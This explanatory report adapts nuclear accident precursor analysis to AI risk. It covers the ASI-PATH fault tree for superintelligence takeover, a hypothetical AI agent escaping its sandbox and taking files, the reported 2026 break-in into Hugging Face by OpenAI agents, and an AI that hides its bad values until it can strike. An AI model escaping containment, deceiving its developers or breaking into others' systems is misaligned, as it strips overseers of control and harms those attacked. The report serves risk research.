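# Mapping partial AI failures onto catastrophe pathways without an accepted risk model

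## How nuclear regulators turn a partial failure into an accident probability

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and little harm followed. How close an incident like this came to catastrophe depends on what else would have had to go wrong and how likely that was.

The established method for nuclear reactors is accident precursor analysis. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, has run an Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979 and released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026. The programme's analysts take events that left the reactor core unharmed and calculate how likely core damage was, given that the event had happened. They can do this because the NRC has plant models that list the equipment and human actions that can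 prevent a disturbance from damaging the core. It is an open question whether any account of AI catastrophe is explicit enough to support the same calculation, but the nuclear method shows what such an account would need to contain.

### The terms

A precursor is an observed event or condition that would have led to an accident if further failures, which the analyst must name, had also occurred. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) uses a looser definition that includes any condition, event or sequence that precedes and leads up to an accident. That definition is sensible for encouraging people to report problems, but it doesn't specify the further failures needed to calculate an accident probability.

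An initiating event is a disturbance that starts a possible accident and requires the barriers to work, such as a reactor losing electricity from the grid. A barrier is anything meant to stop an initiating event from becoming an accident, whether equipment, software, a rule or a person. Examples include an emergency diesel generator and an operator who knows how to start a pump by hand.

Nuclear regulators use two kinds of diagram to connect a partial failure to an accident probability. An event tree starts with an initiating event and branches at each barrier, depending on whether the barrier holds or fails. A fault tree starts with an unwanted outcome and traces it back to the combinations of failures that would produce it, joined by AND and OR. Reactor models use both. For example, the event tree has a branch where emergency power fails, and a fault tree beneath that branch shows how this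 could happen. Generator A AND generator B must both be lost, and generator A is lost if it does not start OR if its cooling water does not arrive.

The outcome at which a tree stops is its end state. The NRC's trees stop at core damage, which need not harm the public. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, notes that every commercial reactor in the United States has a containment building, which adds a barrier between the reactor and the environment. A 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage therefore means a smaller chance of a radioactive release, and a smaller chance still of deaths. The stopping point is to some extent a choice. In the preface to the programme's first study, Minarick and Kukielka (1982), *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, William Cottrell of Oak Ridge National Laboratory remarked that the same rules for selecting events would have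 worked if the end state had been severe damage to the fuel cladding or a full meltdown.

The analysis produces a conditional accident probability, which is the probability that the end state would follow, given that the observed event happened. The most common source of error is common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several barriers at once, so their failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied. The National Academy of Engineering committee warned that a risk model may wrongly treat two failures as independent. It also thought that precursor data could help correct this mistake, because linked failures will occur together more often than the model predicts.

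### From event report to probability

Regulators start with reports that plants must file by law whenever they depart from the terms of their licence or a safety function fails or degrades. NRC inspectors work permanently at every site and penalties are severe, so Sattison describes compliance as virtually absolute. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the next steps.

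Reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory first screen 100 to 200 reports a year against a list of criteria. They keep a report if, for example, the reactor shut down unexpectedly and something else went wrong, if the plant lost its outside power, or if a safety system could not have done its job. They also keep reports of any other event that, in the reviewer's experience, could have resulted in core damage. Screening removes about 85 per cent of reports. The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) records that plants issued 165 reports in 2024, of which screening removed 141. Analysts examined the other 24 and found nine precursors, and an inspection revealed a tenth.

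The analyst then chooses a calculation based on the type of event. If the reactor tripped (shut down suddenly), an initiating event has occurred, and the analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability. If equipment was broken or out of service but nothing disturbed the plant, the analyst calculates how much the probability of core damage rose during the exposure period, the time when the equipment could not have worked. If a trip and a broken component coincide, the analyst does both calculations and keeps the higher figure. The type of event also determines which event trees to use. A loss of grid power starts its own tree, while a broken pump affects every tree in which that pump is a barrier.

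Next, the analyst adapts the general risk model to the event by updating it with what is known. An initiating event that occurred gets a probability of 1.0. Equipment that was out of service is set to "TRUE", which makes its failure certain. Barriers that worked keep their ordinary failure probabilities, because they could have failed.

When equipment outages overlap, the analyst calculates the risk of the overlap separately. In an NRC example, a diesel generator could not run for 15 days, and the plant's other generator was down for maintenance for seven of them. The analyst calculates the increase in accident probability for the eight days with one generator out and for the seven days with both out, then adds the results. To find such overlaps, the analyst searches the plant's other reports going back up to a year.

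The analyst first runs the model without crediting the crew with any repairs, then adds actions that could have restored a lost function. The analyst counts an extra system only if it was in place at the time, it had written procedures, the operators had trained on it, and there would have been time to use it. These conditions guard against crediting the crew with a rescue that someone thought of only afterwards. A second analyst checks every result, and since 2024 the plant's owner has had 30 days to comment on each precursor before the figure becomes final.

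The resulting probability determines how an event is classified. An event at or above 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) is generally a precursor, at 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) an important precursor, and at 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) a significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress. The minimum can be higher for initiating events. If the plant's own figure for an irrecoverable loss of its normal means of removing heat is above 1 in a million, the analyst uses that figure as the threshold. This keeps routine shutdowns from filling the list. A transformer fire that tripped the Waterford plant in March 2024 was assessed at 6 in a million, below the plant's threshold of 18 in a million, so Hunter records it as not being a precursor.

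### A toy example

Suppose a plant has one kind of initiating event, expected once in ten years, and two barriers. The first barrier fails 1 time in 100 and the second 1 time in 50, and the failures are independent. An accident happens only if the initiating event occurs and both barriers fail.

In the first case the initiating event happens and both barriers hold. Nobody is hurt. The analyst sets the initiating event to 1 and leaves the barriers at their usual values:

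1 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 1/5,000, or 2 in 10,000.

The once-in-ten-years figure has dropped out, because the event is no longer a matter of chance.

In the second case nothing happens at all, but an inspector finds that the first barrier has been broken for a month. The chance that the initiating event would have arrived in that month is about 1 in 120. The first barrier now fails with certainty:

1/120 × 1 × 1/50 = 1/6,000, or about 1.7 in 10,000.

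Strictly, the NRC measures the increase over the ordinary risk, so the analyst subtracts the risk for a month with both barriers working. That is 1/120 × 1/5,000, or about 0.02 in 10,000, which hardly changes the answer. A month with a broken barrier and no initiating event was therefore nearly as dangerous as an initiating event with both barriers working. If the initiating event had happened that month, only the second barrier would have been left, and the probability of an accident would have been 1 in 50.

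These figures assume that the barriers fail independently. If 1 initiating event in 1,000 disables both barriers together, as a flood that reaches both pumps would, the probability in the first case rises from 2 in 10,000 to about 12 in 10,000. The shared cause looks negligible beside either barrier's own failure rate, but it multiplies the result by six, and an analyst who did not think of the flood would miss this increase. The second barrier's failure probability must therefore always be the probability that it fails given that the first has failed.

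### A storm in Iowa

On 10 August 2020, a line of thunderstorms crossed Iowa with gusts that the National Weather Service later estimated at about 130 miles an hour. The wind damaged all six of the Duane Arnold nuclear plant's connections to outside power, and the reactor shut down. Both emergency diesel generators, which a brief grid disturbance had started 14 minutes earlier, took over powering the safety equipment. Debris then clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, and the operators bypassed the strainer. Outside power returned after about 25 hours.

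The NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) puts the conditional core damage probability at 8 in 10,000. On the most likely route to core damage, both diesel generators would fail, then both of the high-pressure systems that can feed water to the reactor would fail, and the operators would not restore alternating current within 30 minutes. That route makes up about 35 per cent of the total probability. The plant was more exposed than most because it had only two safety-related generators and no neighbouring unit to draw power from.

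The plant's portable pumps and generators, kept for a prolonged blackout, were a barrier that made an unusually large difference. Without them, the figure would have been about ten times higher, enough to classify the storm as a significant precursor. Nobody used this equipment that day, but the analysis counts it because it would have been available if the installed generators had failed.

The analysis had to account for a common cause, because storm debris threatened the cooling water for both generators. The second strainer was also affected but stayed within its limit. The analyst therefore replaced the model's general figures for shared strainer failures with figures from environmental events, in which about one blockage in eight affects both strainers of a pair. The analyst also had to add the operators' ability to bypass a blocked strainer, which the model had left out, and put the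 chance that they would fail to do so at 1 in 1,000.

Even a mature model has to be adjusted to fit a real event, and some of the adjustments are matters of judgement. Good reliability data for the portable equipment did not exist, so the analyst tripled the failure rates of permanently installed machines. The analyst also removed the standard model's assumption that losing outside power for more than 72 hours leads to core damage. The NRC lists both choices as key uncertainties. Another competent analyst could change the estimate of 8 in 10,000 by some factor, though the list of failures behind it would be much the same.

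The storm tore a small hole in the wall of the reactor building, but the plant's owner concluded that the building would still have prevented a radioactive release. Harm to the public would have required a further failure, which the 8 in 10,000 probability does not include.

Events of this size are rare but account for most of the recorded risk, which a count of incidents would not show. Hunter counts 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 per cent of the total risk.

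### How much of a model the programme had at the start

The *Reactor Safety Study*, published in 1975, was the first probabilistic study of American commercial reactors. In 1978 a committee reviewing it recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission analyze real operating events in the same way. Work began on 15 June 1979, less than three months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania severely damaged a reactor core. The detailed plant models were developed later.

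Minarick and Kukielka went through about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, selected 529 for detailed review, identified 169 as precursors and ranked 52 of those as significant. Their models were crude. They used one set of standard event trees for each of the two American reactor types, and each set covered four initiating events: loss of the main water supply that carries heat away, loss of outside power, a small coolant leak and a break in a steam line. A few unusual events needed their own trees. The trees represented broad functions, such as "emergency power", and took little account of differences between plants.

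The study estimated failure rates from the same reports, dividing the number of times a function had failed by an estimate of how often tests and real events had required it. Where the counts were not enough, the study used engineering judgement. It assigned a 0.9 chance of repair to a failure that operators could quickly correct from the control room, and 0.5 to one that somebody had to fix at the equipment.

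From all this, the study estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. Three Mile Island accounted for about half of that figure. Cottrell wrote that, by one simplified approach, the estimate could be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of ten or a hundred.

The nuclear industry objected to the estimate, and an NRC memorandum, *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), recounts the dispute. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, reworked the important cases and concluded that the estimate was thirty times too high. Some of its reasons were good. The standard trees did not match the equipment that plants had, and they gave operators too little credit for improvising. Others are harder to accept as criticism of an estimate for the 1970s. INPO gave credit for improvements made after Three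 Mile Island, and it counted reactor-years into 1982 but not the precursors from those extra years, which lowers the calculated rate whatever the true risk was. After considering the reviews, the study's contractors lowered their range by less than a quarter.

The Browns Ferry fire shows where the disagreement lay. In March 1975 an engineer at the Alabama plant, looking for air leaks with a candle, set fire to the cables that controlled much of the safety equipment. The study put the conditional probability of core damage at 0.39, while INPO put it below 0.004. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) found that the two used comparable event trees but assigned different probabilities to the branches. The study treated the high-pressure cooling system as certainly lost, while INPO gave its loss a probability of 0.05. For failure to lower the reactor's pressure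 so that other pumps could reach it, the study used 0.25 and INPO 0.06. A few such differences, multiplied along a path, produce a hundredfold gap. The NRC's current list still puts the fire's conditional probability of core damage at 0.4.

Basin and colleagues worked for Science Applications, the firm that had also done much of the original study, so they had some interest in defending it. They defended the method as reasonable for ranking events, but held that its results were "indicators" and not accurate probabilities. The ranking was not fully reliable either. The study and INPO's version both placed Three Mile Island first and the Browns Ferry fire near the top, but a 1978 instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant in California ranked third in the study and sixteenth in INPO's version.

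Minogue reached a similar conclusion, because estimates rely more on extrapolation and less on observation the further they go along an event tree. One key failure rate, for the backup water supply to the steam generators, was based on only eight events. The work was therefore most reliable for identifying which sequences deserved attention, and least reliable for estimating the overall frequency of core damage.

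Models improved slowly, and plant-specific ones came into use with the analysis of the 1994 events. Until then, many incidents did not fit the available models. For 1990, Sattison reports 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that were impractical to analyse or lacked the necessary information. For 1997, there were no events in that second group.

### Four tests

The programme's early years set a fair standard for AI. It would be unreasonable to demand models like those of 2024, which have fault trees for individual plants and decades of failure data. The programme started with a few generic trees, thin statistics and much judgement, and it still gave the NRC a useful list of the events that mattered. But it did have trees, and a legal duty to report supplied it with 19,400 cases. Sattison thought that a precursor programme needs risk assessment mature enough to give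 confidence that the possible accident sequences are known. The National Academy of Engineering committee doubted that anyone could even define precisely which precursors people should report for new technologies without quantitative risk analyses.

A model that is to do for AI incidents what the 1982 trees did for reactor events has to pass four tests.

1. Does it define an end state? The outcome must be specific enough for two analysts to agree on whether it has occurred. It may be an intermediate outcome, as core damage is, if the model makes clear what would still separate it from harm to people.
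2. Does it name the further failures? Given an event that stopped short, the model must list what else would have had to fail, and in what combination, for the end state to follow.
3. Does it have a rule for placing an observed event? An analyst who did not build the model should be able to tell which initiating event or barrier an incident belongs to, and should be able to recognise an incident that fits nowhere. Sattison treats a noteworthy event that cannot be mapped as a sign that the model itself may be inadequate.
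4. Does it give grounds for the branch probabilities? These may be counts from operating records, results of experiments or the stated judgement of experts, but they must allow for common causes and be open enough for a critic to dispute them one branch at a time, as INPO did with the Browns Ferry fire.

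## A fault tree for AI takeover published in 2016

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents ASI-PATH, a fault tree model of how a self-improving AI could seize control of the world and do great harm. Barrett and Baum both worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and had already used a fault tree to model accidental nuclear war.

### Six conditions joined by AND

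The scenario behind the tree has five steps. People build a "seed AI", which can improve its own hardware or software. It goes through a takeoff, a series of increasingly intelligent AIs. The takeoff produces an artificial superintelligence (ASI), significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The ASI gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for it to dominate the world completely. Finally, it uses that advantage to cause a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction.

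The top event is the catastrophe, which occurs only if an ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage and its actions are unsafe. It gains the advantage only if superintelligence through takeoff is possible, somebody creates a seed AI, and containment fails. Its actions are unsafe only if human attempts to make its goals safe fail, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it. Because all six conditions are necessary, preventing any one of them would prevent this catastrophe.

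### The branches underneath

Any one of several routes is enough to create a seed AI. Engineers might build an AI with roughly human-level ability in everything. They might build a "self-improvement specialist", weaker than people at most things but talented at coding and AI research, or a system modelled partly on the brain. They might also emulate a whole brain, which takes three steps joined by AND: scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form, and running the result. Nodes labelled "other" cover any remaining routes.

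Containment is any measure that keeps an ASI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. It has two parts. Takeoff limits stop an AI from improving itself into a superintelligence. They fail if a fast or slow takeoff occurs despite them, through more hardware, faster hardware or better software. Superintelligence containment restrains an AI that has already taken off. It fails if the developers never install any or if the ASI escapes.

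Barrett and Baum's text is inconsistent about the gate between these two parts. In one sentence containment fails if either part fails (an OR gate), and in the next it fails only if both do (an AND gate). The second reading makes more sense, because an AI that takes off but stays confined has not gained control of anything. If each part independently failed half the time, containment would fail 75 per cent of the time with an OR gate and 25 per cent with an AND gate.

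The authors drew two versions of the branch on human attempts to make the AI's goals safe, because researchers did not agree on what would work. One version sorts the attempts into those that rely on mathematical proof, those that train the AI towards good goals as it grows, and all others. Each kind can fail in five ways joined by OR: nobody tries, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can occur before or during takeoff, which makes 30 bottom nodes.

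The other version lists specific safety measures, and two of its gates are labelled "AND/OR?" because the authors did not know which was right. One of these gates covers four kinds of measure that developers could build into a seed AI, such as goals that stay stable as it improves itself. If any one measure is enough for safety, the branch fails only if all four fail, so the gate is AND. If safety needs all four, the branch fails if any one fails, so the gate is OR. If each measure independently had a 30 per cent chance of failing, the branch would have a less than 1 per cent chance of failing with AND and a 76 per cent chance with OR.

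Barrett and Baum also added five interventions to the tree, each a decision that could change the probability of particular nodes. Review boards for risky research could affect each type of seed AI project and whether developers install containment. Enhancing human abilities could help people keep up during a slow takeoff. Confinement, meaning restrictions built into the AI, and enforcement by other AIs could both make it harder for an ASI to escape. Encouraging safety research could affect all 30 goal-safety nodes.

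These branches all came from published arguments, not from incidents or operating records. The routes to a seed AI draw heavily on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the interventions draw heavily on a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy.

### The numbers that followed

The 2016 fault tree was described as version 1.0 and has no probabilities, which were left for later. Even without them, it was expected to help people discuss the risk, find the main uncertainties, and decide which "short-term and medium-term precursor events to monitor".

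The companion chapter *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) explains how to estimate the probabilities. It warns that large parts of any such model will have no empirical data, so experts will have to supply the figures. The chapter also uses event trees to forecast whether and when somebody could build an ASI, but not to follow an incident forward to its possible outcomes, as a precursor analyst would.

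In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) assigned probabilities to the six main conditions. They assumed three were certain: superintelligence is possible, somebody creates a seed AI, and nothing deters the ASI. For the other three, they estimated the probabilities implied by Bostrom's arguments and by those of Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who disputes much of Bostrom's case. They weighted the two sets of estimates by how plausible they found each man's arguments.

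| Condition | Probability on Bostrom's arguments | Probability on Goertzel's arguments | Weight given to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Humans fail to make the goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Multiplying down the columns gives a probability of catastrophe of about 0.51 on Bostrom's arguments and 0.1 on Goertzel's. The authors' weights give about 0.25. They produced these figures "with little effort", mainly for illustration, and had little confidence in any of them. They thought 0.25 was probably too high, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, partly because people may never create a seed AI.

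The calculation also leaves out a common cause of failure, because it counts the effect of deception on containment but not on goal correction. The two containment figures differ because Bostrom thinks an AI could hide its bad values until it was strong enough to strike, while Goertzel thinks a weak AI would give itself away. But developers who cannot see that an AI has bad values will struggle both to contain it in time and to correct its goals, so one successful deception could defeat both barriers. Baum and colleagues did find a different link between the two, in that strict confinement makes escape less likely but may also cut the AI off from the human contact it needs to learn human values.

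No second version of ASI-PATH appears to have followed, though other researchers have since quantified AI risks with their own models. Baum, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, returned to the subject in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024) but did not use the fault tree. He listed seven characteristics that an AI might need to take over: dangerous goals, and the abilities to increase its own intelligence, plan strategically, manipulate people, hack, develop technology and produce economic value. He cautioned that these may be neither necessary nor sufficient, and he did not specify how the six abilities combine because the theory was too uncertain.

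### Applying the four tests

ASI-PATH only partly defines its end state. Barrett and Baum chose not to define a major global catastrophe, because the definition depends on contested moral questions. They assumed only that losing control to an ASI would not be a catastrophe in itself. An analyst could easily add a threshold. For example, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) defines a catastrophe as serious global damage with ten million or more deaths. Decisive strategic advantage could also serve as an intermediate end state, like core damage in a reactor, because the tree lists what would still separate it from catastrophe. However, an AI might have this advantage without using it, so two analysts could disagree about whether the AI had reached that point.

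The tree is more useful for identifying which further failures would still be needed. If an event satisfied one of the six conditions, the analyst would know which five remained. The lower branches are less helpful because some of the gates are uncertain and the "other" nodes could contain anything.

The 2016 version provides no basis for assigning probabilities to its branches. Readers can at least challenge the 2017 estimates one at a time, as they could the estimates for the Browns Ferry fire. But Baum and colleagues had no data comparable to the equipment failure rates available to analysts in the first reactor study.

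The tree also has no rule for placing an observed event. Suppose a company tests an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. It keeps the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access. The agent finds a flaw in the sandbox, reaches the internet and copies some files from another company's server. Engineers notice and shut the agent down within a day.

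The agent's actions do not fit the "containment fails" node, despite its name, because in ASI-PATH that node means an ASI has gained a decisive strategic advantage, and the agent has only gained some files. They do not fit the node for an ASI escaping its containment either, because the agent is not superintelligent. Barrett and Baum say that developers could confine a seed AI before any takeoff, but they drew no node for a seed AI that gets out. If the agent had taken over servers to run and improve copies of itself, an analyst might consider the node for takeoff through more hardware, but that node would still require an actual takeoff.

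| Condition | Status after the sandbox escape |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence through takeoff is possible | Open: the escape has little bearing on it |
| Somebody creates a seed AI | Open: this depends on whether the agent can improve itself |
| Containment fails | Open: the agent has no decisive strategic advantage |
| Humans fail to make the goals safe | Open: the escape is a bad sign, but the node concerns a future ASI |
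| The AI does not make its own goals safe | Open: this also concerns a future ASI |
| Nothing deters the ASI | Open: there is no ASI to deter |

A reactor analyst would set the probability of the event that happened to 1 and calculate the rest, but this tree has no node that corresponds to the escape. The escape might reasonably make an analyst more worried about containment or goal safety, but the tree provides no way to calculate how much more. If the analyst matched the escape by name to "containment fails" and set that node to 1, the weighted estimates of Baum and colleagues would give an absurd result, a probability of about 0.5 that the theft of a few files leads to a global catastrophe.

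### Whether today's agents are seed AIs

Today's agents most resemble the self-improvement specialist, and they already help to build their successors. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's main estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounts for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

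These findings are hard to represent in a fault tree whose seed AI node can only be true or false. Anthropic's safety policy uses a rate. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concludes that Anthropic has crossed it. That still falls short of an AI improving itself on its own. The Decoder reports that Anthropic treats full recursive self-improvement, limited only by computing power, as one of several possible scenarios.

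Barrett and Baum's slow takeoff allows significant human intervention, so ASI-PATH could arguably cover a company where people and AIs improve the models together. But the self-improving system would then be the whole research operation, including its staff, chips and many models. The agent that left its sandbox would be one small part of that operation, so its escape would not start a takeoff, and people could not stop one by shutting it down.

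Many other events at AI companies have no node for the same reason. An agent can break into another firm's systems without improving itself, and several agents can cooperate in an attack that none could carry out alone. A company can also voluntarily give an AI control of important systems, so the AI doesn't have to escape. Barrett and Baum's companion chapter has a simpler tree in which people can build an ASI directly OR through recursive self-improvement. That tree doesn't assume that recursive self-improvement is necessary, but it still covers only superintelligent systems.

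Sotala's scheme is broader and requires neither superintelligence nor self-improvement. An AI with only the "crucial capabilities" for a takeover, such as cyberwarfare or social manipulation, could be dangerous enough. The scheme separately considers how an AI could become autonomous. An AI might escape through a technical weakness, its owners might release it, or it might remain officially confined while people follow all its advice. The sandbox escape fits easily under the first of these. However, the scheme lists alternatives without connecting them through gates, so placing the event in it does not show which further failures would lead to catastrophe.

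### The value of stating necessary conditions

The best argument for a tree like ASI-PATH is that people using it have to state every condition their scenario needs. They have to explain why all six conditions would hold if they think AI takeover is likely, or which one would fail if they think it impossible. Baum and colleagues traced much of the dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel to three nodes, even though the numbers Baum's team used were little more than guesses.

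The tree's weakness is that it is only as complete as the literature behind it. It has three nodes for whole brain emulation but none for agents built on language models, which have to go under a general heading or "other". Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) argues that AI could gain control by several routes, each sufficient by itself. If that is right, the tree's six conditions are necessary only for the route that Barrett and Baum drew. An analyst who relied on the tree might dismiss a sandbox escape as harmless when it was a serious partial failure on another route.

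Reactor analysts faced a milder version of this problem in 1982, when a few unusual events did not fit the standard trees, so they drew new ones. AI analysts could do the same for sandbox escapes, but they would first have to work out how an agent with stolen files and a day of internet access could cause a catastrophe, and what would normally stop it.

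## Scenario models that put numbers on AI-enabled attacks

Security analysts know a good deal about how human criminals get into a computer network, what they do next and what usually stops them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, use this kind of knowledge to estimate how much harm AI adds when people misuse it (*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025).

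These scenario models calculate risk by multiplying three quantities: how often something starts a harmful chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much harm results. The first corresponds to the frequency of an initiating event in reactor risk analysis, and the second to the probability that every barrier fails.

### The six steps

1. The analysts choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The team's cybersecurity examples allow 560 combinations, so the analysts keep a small set that is plausible, mostly common in past records, and likely to change with AI.
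2. They break each scenario into numbers that an expert could estimate. For attacks by people, they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year, because AI might attract new attackers as well as speed up existing ones.
3. They estimate these numbers for attackers who get no useful help from AI. This baseline draws on crime statistics, case studies and expert review.
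4. They choose measures of what AI models can do. In practice these are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Incident reports could also serve, but Murray and colleagues judged them too scarce.
5. Experts link the benchmarks to the scenario. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at a step if it had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them.
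6. A computer combines the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. It turns each answer into a probability distribution, draws one value at random from each distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The result is a distribution of estimates for annual damage.

To test whether a reviewer would catch bad baseline figures, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The test used only one reviewer and covered only figures for ordinary crime, which are easier to judge than the effect of AI.

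### Ransomware against a small company

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. In one, gangs of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They break in through unpatched internet-facing software, copy confidential data and encrypt the company's files. They then demand money to unlock the files and keep the data private.

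The baseline assumes ten such gangs. The team started with about 700 groups and individuals that use ransomware supplied by larger operators, and assumed that about 200 of them are gangs of this size. It estimated that 40 per cent of those gangs attack companies of the right size, that 40 per cent of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 per cent of those break in through software flaws. The result is about nine gangs, which the team rounded to ten, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

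The figure of 200 attempts per gang per year is less well supported. An estimate based on working hours gave 150. One based on past successes gave 350, and one based on how many ransoms a gang needs to keep going gave 400. The last two assumed that about 10 per cent of attempts succeed. Using the model's own success rate of 6.4 per cent would raise them to about 550 and 625.

For the attack itself, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what real attackers do into 14 tactics. Nine of these can fail in the ransomware scenario, and the attack succeeds only if the gang completes all nine. Multiplying their baseline probabilities gives the 6.4 per cent. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, made up of $650,000 for recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since about 30 per cent of victims pay. The baseline damage is therefore:

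10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year.

The table below compares the most likely baseline values with the values for gangs with AI. For the AI estimates, the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the role of five different security specialists. The last column is for a hypothetical AI that can reliably do all the tasks in the two benchmarks the team used.

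| Quantity | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that masters the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Break in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Find valuable systems and data | 85% | 81% | 81% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
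| Gather the data | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 91% | 91% |
| Encrypt files and block recovery | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.65m | $0.70m | $0.76m |

Small differences between the columns may mean nothing. The team did not estimate AI's effect on steps that already succeed at least 85 per cent of the time, yet the figure for sending the data out rises from 85 to 91 per cent. That rise probably comes from how the team fitted its distributions. The equal rise for breaking in, from 60 to 66 per cent, may partly have the same cause.

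The totals are also hard to compare because the baseline is a product of single best guesses, while the total for the best AI of October 2025 is the peak of a lopsided distribution. That peak, the most likely damage, is $103 million a year, almost the same as the baseline figure, but 90 per cent of the simulated results fall between $9 million and $1.7 billion. Multiplying the nine probabilities in the middle column gives a success rate of about 11 per cent, whereas the simulated success rate peaks at 1.6 per cent, because a low draw at any one step pulls down the whole product.

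The two AI columns do come from the same procedure. Between them, the most likely damage nearly doubles, from $103 million to $196 million, and the most likely success rate rises from 1.6 to 4.4 per cent.

Nine human experts also worked through this scenario and expected AI to increase the total risk much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. The two groups gave similar probabilities for the steps of the attack, but the simulated experts gave figures up to 70 per cent lower for quantities such as the number of gangs. No records exist that could show which group was closer. The other eight scenarios rely on simulated experts alone, and Murray and colleagues advise against using any of the exact figures to make decisions.

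### An attack that stops halfway

The team built this model to forecast annual damage, but an analyst could also use it to assess a partial failure. Suppose a gang breaks into a small logistics company, runs its code and gains administrator rights. The company notices and disconnects the gang before it finds anything else. As in a reactor analysis, the analyst sets the three completed steps to 1 and leaves the other six at their usual values:

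1 × 1 × 1 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.30.

The incident had about a 30 per cent chance of becoming a full ransomware attack, and the expected damage was about $250,000. ASI-PATH could not support this calculation because it had no node for a partial break-in.

The calculation works here because the completed steps are the first three in the chain. The model cannot give the probability of any tactic given any other. It also treats each step as a complete success or a complete failure, so it cannot represent a gang that has copied half the data.

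The probability of passing each later step must also assume that the attacker has passed the earlier ones. Suppose half of all companies are well defended and stop 90 per cent of attackers at each of two steps, while the other half stop only 10 per cent. On average, attackers pass each step half the time, but they pass both 41 per cent of the time, because an attacker who has passed the first step is probably inside a weakly defended company. Multiplying the two averages would give only 25 per cent.

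Murray and colleagues asked their experts for the probability of each step given success at the previous one, which solves this problem in principle. However, some of the baseline evidence comes from surveys of how many companies have a particular defence. Those surveys cover companies in general, and a company that a gang has already breached probably has weaker defences than average.

The model also has no step for the AI company's safeguards, a barrier that matters for AI incidents. It assumes that attackers have full use of the AI, because determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards. The model therefore couldn't record a case in which an AI company detected the gang and closed its account.

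### Networks of causes and bands of risk

The ransomware model is a simple Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that feed into it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader network that Jackson and Raman had developed with another team. It models the factors that together determine whether an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a risk threshold. Crossing the threshold could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

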